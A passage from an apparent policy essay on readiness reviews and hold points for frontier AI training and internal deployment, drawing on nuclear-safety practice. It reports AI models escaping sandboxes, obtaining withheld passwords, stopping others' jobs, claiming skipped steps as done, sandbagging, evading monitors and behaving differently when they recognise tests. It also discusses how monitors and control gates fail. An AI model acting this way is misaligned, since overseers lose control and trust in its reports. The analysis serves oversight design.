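The answer works only if the steps give a warning. Operators loading fuel can plot their neutron counts and predict where the reactor will become critical. AI developers have no equally reliable way to predict dangerous skills. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for tests with a margin for a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it could not use its methods to predict such a margin with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal because capabilities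 were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but added that it might need quantitative predictions later. By February 2026 it found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for AI research ability, and its assessments were more subjective than it wanted.

This supports using frequent hold points with narrow steps between them, but it also suggests that the hold points could fail. The results would be even worse if a model behaved well only when it detected a test. The plutonium casting crew at Los Alamos worked more carefully in front of observers, and there is no established way to stop a capable model from doing the same.

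Some protection also has to be complete before the first step. A model may acquire strong hacking skills in pretraining, so its first hour with tools could be as dangerous as any later one. Limiting it to a few tasks a day would not help much if one successful escape was enough. Similarly, running an accelerator at low beam power does not stop its helium from filling a room.

However, the objection applies less to the accidents that have happened. OpenAI did not need to foresee a new kind of intelligence to learn that its monitoring had gaps or that its automatic shutdown did not work. Ordinary readiness reviews are good at finding such faults. They are much worse at judging whether a design is adequate for untested conditions, as the waste plant in Idaho showed. A sensible review of a training run would therefore certify the controls and the plan for the next step, and state explicitly that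 it had not certified the model.

OpenAI's restart in October shows how far present practice is from such a review. The company had tightened its security and barred internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. TechSpot had reported that OpenAI would validate the fixes itself and would not resume training the model that escaped. OpenAI described the restart publicly on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Even DOE's rules, which require permission to restart after a DOE-ordered shutdown, do not clearly cover a voluntary stop like OpenAI's.

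### Proposals and objections

The idea of justifying training in advance predates this year's accidents. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted training as development. The autumn 2026 proposals go further, since several would apply to every leading company.

OpenAI wants developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would assess how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity is easy to calculate at any checkpoint, but it is only indirectly related to danger.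 OpenAI did not specify where the first threshold would be or what a company would have to show to pass it, so the proposal does not yet define a result that would stop a training run.

Shared rules would at least deal with the competitive disadvantage of stopping alone, which OpenAI says it faced when it paused. Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) had already called for mandatory national safety rules based on capability. Such rules would have to use the capability of earlier models or checkpoints as a trigger, because the new model's capability is unknown when training starts.

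*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a US policy proposal from November 2026, would have government agencies set hazard levels for AI, modelled on DOE's nuclear hazard categories and on biosafety levels, with required safeguards for each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish them within six months. The proposal is right that AI has no common hazard scale. But DOE can estimate a nuclear facility's category from the material it will hold, while the compute in a training plan is a much poorer guide to what the model will be able to do. Six months is probably enough time to write provisional levels, but far too short to learn whether they are accurate.

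Anthropic's chief executive also wants new laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators working inside companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. A training review is compatible with this view because it delays particular runs until their controls are ready, but it would do little to slow AI development overall if every run passed.

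Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against a closely related plan, in which auditors could stop development if a company's argument for deploying a model did not convince them. Westover thinks a check at deployment may come too late and would miss other dangers, such as the theft of research ideas from a company that has not yet built a dangerous model. The auditors' judgments would also be confusing and controversial, because nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Under commercial pressure, companies would probably get approval and carry on as before.

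A readiness review before training would partly answer the complaint about timing, because it would come months before deployment. It would not protect research ideas unless the reviewers examined security across the company. The complaint about approval is harder to answer, because DOE has binding rules and decades of experience, yet its managers still sent unready facilities to review and its reviewers passed the Idaho plant. An AI company that chose its own reviewers and passing standard could easily do worse.

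Asking reviewers a narrower question would reduce this danger. They can disagree about whether a model is safe and still agree that the stop took four minutes when the plan allowed one. If the company had published its prerequisites before the review, it would also be harder to approve a run that didn't meet them without anyone noticing. But this narrower review leaves open whether the model is safe, which is the most important uncertainty. The run therefore also needs hold points, and there may be some runs that a company should not start at all.

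The News International reports that Robinson, the former safety lead, blames OpenAI's culture for its problems more than any missing rule. Los Alamos is good evidence that a review cannot repair a culture by itself, but a written rule can help people who are already worried. The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives had to persuade them that security mattered more than the release date. If the company had agreed months earlier that no model could use tools until certain controls had passed a test, the employees could have pointed to the failed test, and the executives would have had to explain why they were waiving the rule.

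## Could one govern the use of new AI models inside their companies?

Reviewers have a model to test by the time a company's own staff start using it (internal deployment), but a review held before training cannot certify the model because it does not exist yet. Internal deployment often begins well before the public hears of the model. For example, Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026.

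Starting to use a new AI model inside a company is more like starting up a nuclear facility than training the model is, because the system is already built and there is a moment when the hazard first arises. That moment comes when the model starts work as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself with access to the company's code, computers and staff. Its mistakes should stay in a test environment until then, but afterwards it could delete a colleague's work or publish a secret. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists eight serious dangers that Anthropic considers, including a model that sabotages safety research, hides weaknesses in code or corrupts the training data of later models.

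The start of a new AI use is also easier to miss than a reactor start, since nobody can load reactor fuel by accident. An engineer can give a model a new permission by changing one line in a settings file, and the company can then run thousands of copies of that model.

### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let its staff use a new version of a model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview explains that the model's rapid progress worried the company enough to add a gate. For 24 hours, only a small test group could use the model, and nobody could use it in agent tools such as Claude Code. Meanwhile a team of alignment, interpretability and security staff ran about a dozen sets of tests, including:

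- an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a second version in which researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test;
- a replay of a week of real requests from staff to coding agents;
- checks on whether the model deliberately did badly in tests of dangerous skills;
- attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important encryption keys.

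The team combined the results into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before they lifted the block. The team had found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and the model had refused to help with the thefts. But the model was better than its predecessor at doing a hidden side task without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes claimed to have completed steps that it had skipped. Staff got access on 24 February.

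The review missed the worst behaviour. Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher running the test. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on public websites unasked. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, it stopped everyone's similar jobs. In several cases it obtained passwords or keys that the company had deliberately withheld. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky these versions were when it first deployed them.

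The company gave three reasons for the failure. Its automated auditor could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions, the 24-hour limit encouraged the team to look for blatant faults, and a small test group could not produce the variety of work that the whole company would.

The third problem seems hard to avoid. Anthropic found that early versions tried to hide a forbidden action in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions. If the rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, and 50 testers gave the model 40 tasks each, they would have about a 2% chance of seeing at least one attempt. If 3,000 employees then gave it 100 tasks a day each, there would be about three attempts on the first day. A longer review would catch more common faults, but only wide use produces enough cases to reveal the rare ones. Monitoring during the first weeks of use is therefore part of the review, much as measurements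 at low power are part of starting a reactor.

Anthropic still thought the gate was worth having and plans to repeat it, with rehearsals on earlier versions. This seems right, since a day's delay is a small burden and the tests did give early signs of some later problems.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a model that stays inside

OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability, and then added its own check on internal use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before more staff could use Astra as a coding agent. OpenAI also encrypted the saved copies of the model, monitored all of the model's tool use, and paused any work that did not meet the new rules.

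| | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Astra (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gate | 24 hours | Not given |
| Tests | About a dozen sets | Alignment tests that could block use |
| Who lifted the restriction | Research leaders | Not given |
| Published result | No consistent hidden goals; a few dozen significant incidents later | About half as many serious flags as its predecessor in a simulation |

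The simulation used more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, so it was probably closer to real work than most tests. But the rate is unstated, so half of it could still be too high.

Google DeepMind extended its safety framework to large internal deployments in September 2025. It reviews a safety case before such a deployment if the model has reached one of the company's thresholds for accelerating AI research. The review therefore happens only if the company recognises that a model has reached a threshold.

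A review required only before release would miss some models entirely. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 described "Model 2", which was somewhat more capable than the company's best released model. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 had not been through all the tests Anthropic runs before a release, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports.

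Some of those tests matter less if no outsider will use the model. But thezvi reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. The company would naturally want to use such a model for research, where a hidden fault could affect later models.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, directly addresses internal use. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it reviews risks before using a frontier model extensively inside the company, and how it manages the risk of a model getting around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. It does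 not require anyone outside the company to approve a model's first use, and the company largely decides what "extensively" means.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law in many ways, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

The EU's code of practice requires a full risk assessment before a company puts a model on the European market. The preamble to the AI Act suggests that a model may not count as on the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. Model 2 might therefore not need the assessment, although this would be harder to argue for a model that writes the software behind a public product.

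GovAI notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks were a foundation for all three laws. This may be why the laws mostly require companies to write their own rules, follow them and report. These reports help investigators after an accident, but a company could deploy a model to its whole staff and replace it with another between two quarterly summaries.

### From 30 testers to the whole company

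The 24-hour review has also interested people outside the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls it an important and overlooked detail, and argues for staged deployment with repeated authorisation. An invented company of 4,000 people shows how this could work. It wants to give all its staff a new model as a coding agent, and it divides the start into three stages:

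| Stage | Users | What the model may do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 testers | Work in a sandbox on copies of old projects | 3 working days |
| 2 | 400 engineers | Read current code and propose changes, which a person must approve | 10 working days |
| 3 | All 4,000 staff | Change code, start computing jobs and work unattended overnight | No limit |

The model has no access at any stage to its own weights or the software that monitors it. Eight reviewers who did not train the model and are not responsible for its schedule examine the arrangements before stage 2 and again before stage 3. The prerequisites for the first review include a list of every system the model's account can access, two people on call at all hours who can stop every copy of the model, and a rehearsal of the stop using an older model.

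By the end of stage 2, the engineers have given the model 12,000 tasks. The reviewers report five findings:

| Finding | Class for stage 3 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor does not cover agents started by the overnight scheduler | Pre-start | Stage 3 depends on unattended work |
| In four tasks, the model searched for passwords after a tool refused it access | Pre-start | With wider access, it could reach important systems |
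| A stop takes nine minutes to reach every copy, but the plan allows two | Pre-start | The company has failed its own safety requirement |
| In about 1% of tasks, the model reports tests that it did not run | Post-start | Other software repeats every test before a change takes effect |
| The staff guidance still describes the previous model | Post-start | No important control depends on it |

Even a rate as low as four password searches in 12,000 tasks would produce about 27 searches a day if each of the 4,000 staff gave the model 20 tasks a day.

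Removing the passwords from every computer that agents use is a better correction than training the model to stop searching for them. The reviewers can check for themselves that the passwords are gone, and the correction works however often the model searches. If the company instead retrained the model and repeated the trial, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 4,000, at 95% confidence, even if another 12,000 tasks produced no searches. That is barely better than the original 1 in 3,000. The training might also teach the model to search in ways the monitor does not notice.

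A finding's class can change from one stage to the next. The scheduler's gap did not matter in stage 2, because nobody could run the model overnight. The false reports about tests would be a pre-start finding if no other software repeated the tests. The company should therefore reclassify every open finding before each stage, including any it allowed to wait last time.

Delaying access to a new model is fairly cheap. If the model makes staff 5% more productive and each employee costs the company $2,000 per working day, withholding it from all 4,000 employees costs $400,000 a day. The first two stages would cost at most $5.2 million, less than the $6 million lost by idling the imaginary training cluster for one day. The company might value lost research time more highly, but many of its best researchers could be among the 400 early users.

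### When to review again

A company may produce many versions of a model in the last months of training, and a full review of each would be impractical. It would be reasonable to require a new review after any of these changes:

- further training that moves the model's test results outside a range set in advance;
- a new tool, access to more sensitive data, or the removal of a step that needs a person's approval;
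- a new kind of work, especially training or monitoring other models;
- a large increase in the number of copies or in how long they run unattended;
- the removal or weakening of a control, such as switching off a monitor to save computing power;
- a shutdown for safety reasons.

Reviewers should compare the new arrangement with the last one that passed review, as at a nuclear facility, so that small changes cannot add up unnoticed. This should apply whether or not the company plans to release the model.

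Written triggers are not enough if staff can bypass them by mistake. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was still building controls at the end of August to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. The most reliable arrangement would be for the software that grants permissions to refuse the model access to a tool unless there is a current approval.

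### Bringing back a withdrawn model

The best published examples of a return to service involve the environments in which companies train and test models. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, including tasks that a model could complete only by cheating, and each faulty environment had to be recertified after repair. But it also found that staff had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments had stayed in use. A second person should probably have to agree before anyone dismisses a warning.

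Anthropic stopped some work again that summer, after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic resumed its internal hacking tests after moving the riskiest ones to stronger sandboxes and installing a monitor that blocks escape attempts. It kept some high-risk training environments closed until a person could inspect them. These conditions were closely related to the causes, as they should be when restarting a laboratory.

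A withdrawn model could return in the same way. The company would find the cause, correct it, test the correction on both the original case and new ones, and put the model back at an early stage with few users.

The code a model wrote and the settings it changed also remain after it stops, and any passwords it may have read still work. The company should inspect the changes and replace the passwords even if it never uses the model again. Another model may already be running faulty code that the first one wrote.

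### Tests that a model may recognise

Each of these reviews assumes that a model behaves in a test much as it will at work. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behaviour tests, Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos Preview was considering whether it was in a test, though the model did not write this down. The company thought the rate was low enough for the tests, together with other evidence, to give a reasonably comprehensive picture.

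This depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose a model would break a rule in 1 of every 100 tempting situations, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a random 29% of 1,000 tests, reviewers would expect about seven violations. If it recognises 99% of them, reviewers would expect 0.1 and would probably see none. A model could recognise 29% of all tests but a much higher share of the most tempting ones, because a temptation such as a password left in plain view looks like a trap. Reviewers therefore need the recognition rate for each kind of test.

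OpenAI used traps of this kind after its models attacked Hugging Face. It gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the older model Sol tried this in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Some of this large improvement could come from Astra recognizing traps better. OpenAI later added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should also consider its findings on test recognition.

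Reviewers have also relied on the reasoning that many models write out before they act, but this evidence is getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could avoid detection. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes OpenAI admitting that it would probably not catch a model doing this covertly. It also quotes an OpenAI monitoring researcher who was "very worried" that Astra was already doing it on safety tasks.

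Most of these results come from experiments in which researchers told the model to evade a monitor, so they measure its ability to do so rather than its inclination. OpenAI's tests also suggest that Astra breaks security rules less often than Sol. But a review has to protect the company even if it misjudges the model's inclinations. The company should therefore retest its monitors with each new model, even if they worked for the last one, and reviewers should give more weight to controls that work whatever the model intends, such as a network with no route to the internet.

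Reviewers can also check the results of ordinary work, as inspectors at Los Alamos could by opening glove boxes at random. An AI company could pick finished tasks at random and compare the files the agent opened with those each task required. The records of opened files should come from separate software that the agent cannot change.

### Who could refuse

The Department of Energy (DOE) can refuse a start because it owns the site and controls the contractor's contract. An AI company owns the model and the computers, employs the reviewers, and usually gives itself permission. Four kinds of body could provide a check:

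| Body | What it can do about internal use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal safety committee | Advise, or refuse if the company gives it a veto | Executives can overrule it or change its powers |
| Board or trust | Overrule executives, if its powers extend that far | It depends on them for information |
| Outside evaluator | Test the model and report problems | The company chooses it and controls its access |
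| Government | Refuse, if a law allows it | It has fewer experts and may want the model itself |

Only an internal committee could easily make a decision within a day. OpenAI's committee only advises the company's leaders. At Anthropic, research leaders lifted the block on Mythos Preview, although researchers were likely to benefit most from using it. A better approach is the rule OpenAI introduced for training runs in September, which lets any one of several senior leaders veto a run. A company could extend this rule to internal deployment and also give a veto to someone whose work does not depend on the new model.

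Boards are under less schedule pressure, but they usually hear about a model late. The trust that helps govern Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but did not, and thezvi thinks it should next time. The report covered events up to 15 July, so even a prompt review would have come after staff had started using the models. The Next Web reports that senior people at Anthropic disagreed about whether to raise the company's risk rating. A board could insist on taking an afternoon to hear both sides of such a disagreement before a model goes into wide use.

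Outside evaluators often know more about testing than a board or a regulator does. Several tested Mythos Preview, and in August Anthropic was planning an independent review of the summer's incidents by METR, the research organisation. But an internal team conducted the 24-hour review. Evaluators can also create hazards, since the open internet connection was in an evaluator's environment. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm before every test that the sandbox is sealed, which amounts to a small readiness review.

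Governments have stopped access to models before. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*. Customers were using Fable 5 again by the end of August. This is evidence that a government can act quickly when it has a suitable law, but export controls are a poor substitute for checking whether a model's monitor works.

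The US government also has trouble learning what happens inside the companies. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Congressman Casar (2026) complained that the company had not answered when asked how many times in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised container. A DOE official could get the equivalent figure from a contractor's records.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a better example than DOE for a government that wants authority over private AI companies. The NRC does not own the reactors it licenses or need what they produce, yet it could keep the NIST reactor shut until NIST had justified a restart. A defence department that wanted to use a new model would have the same conflict of interest that DOE had at Rocky Flats. An AI regulator would still have to hire enough experts to decide within days, because a company is unlikely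 to wait six months for permission to use a model that will be out of date by then.

### The disputes of 2026

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its duty to pause was partly about who should have authority over pauses. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive arguing that one company should not bind itself while its competitors are "blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

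This is a serious argument against a pause with no clear end, but a much weaker one against a two-week review, because a competitor gains little in two weeks and the company's engineers are already using the model during the second stage. But a review could turn into a long pause if reviewers found a fault that nobody knew how to correct, and a company that had given up its duty to pause would then be free to continue.

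The new policy took effect on 24 February, the day Anthropic's staff gained access to Mythos Preview. There is no public evidence that the two decisions were connected. But Anthropic was deploying the model that had worried it enough to create a new gate, and from that day the decision to stop depended on the company's judgment at the time.

If regulators become involved, the law will have to settle who must prove what. One option is to let the government block a model only after proving to a court that it is dangerous. A judge would hear both sides, and companies would be protected from officials who might block a model for political reasons. But this reverses the burden of proof in a readiness review, where the contractor must show that it is ready and an official can refuse because the evidence is poor. The government would have to prove a danger using test results and logs that only the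 company had. Under the same standard at a plutonium laboratory, DOE would have to prove that an accident was likely before it could tell the contractor to repair the fan.

As a compromise, a regulator could refuse permission if the company had not met its published prerequisites, and the company could appeal to a court. The regulator would need to prove only that a prerequisite was not met, for example that a stop took nine minutes when the plan allowed two, and not that the model was dangerous.

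By the end of August, some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for greater coordination on the pace of AI development. Anthropic thinks this coordination requires government and industry to work together, and it wants the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate as soon as possible.

Until then, each company largely decides for itself when to stop and when to continue. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release in the summer, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run after putting new safety requirements in place. This is evidence that a company can hold back its own work for a few weeks, but OpenAI also wrote the requirements and judged whether it had met them.

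A company can also respond to a risky model by keeping it for internal use only. This would protect the public from misuse of the model, but the model could still have access to the company's code and computers, and could help build its successors. It would also not undergo the reviews that companies and European law require for a release, so a review before internal use might be the only one it had.
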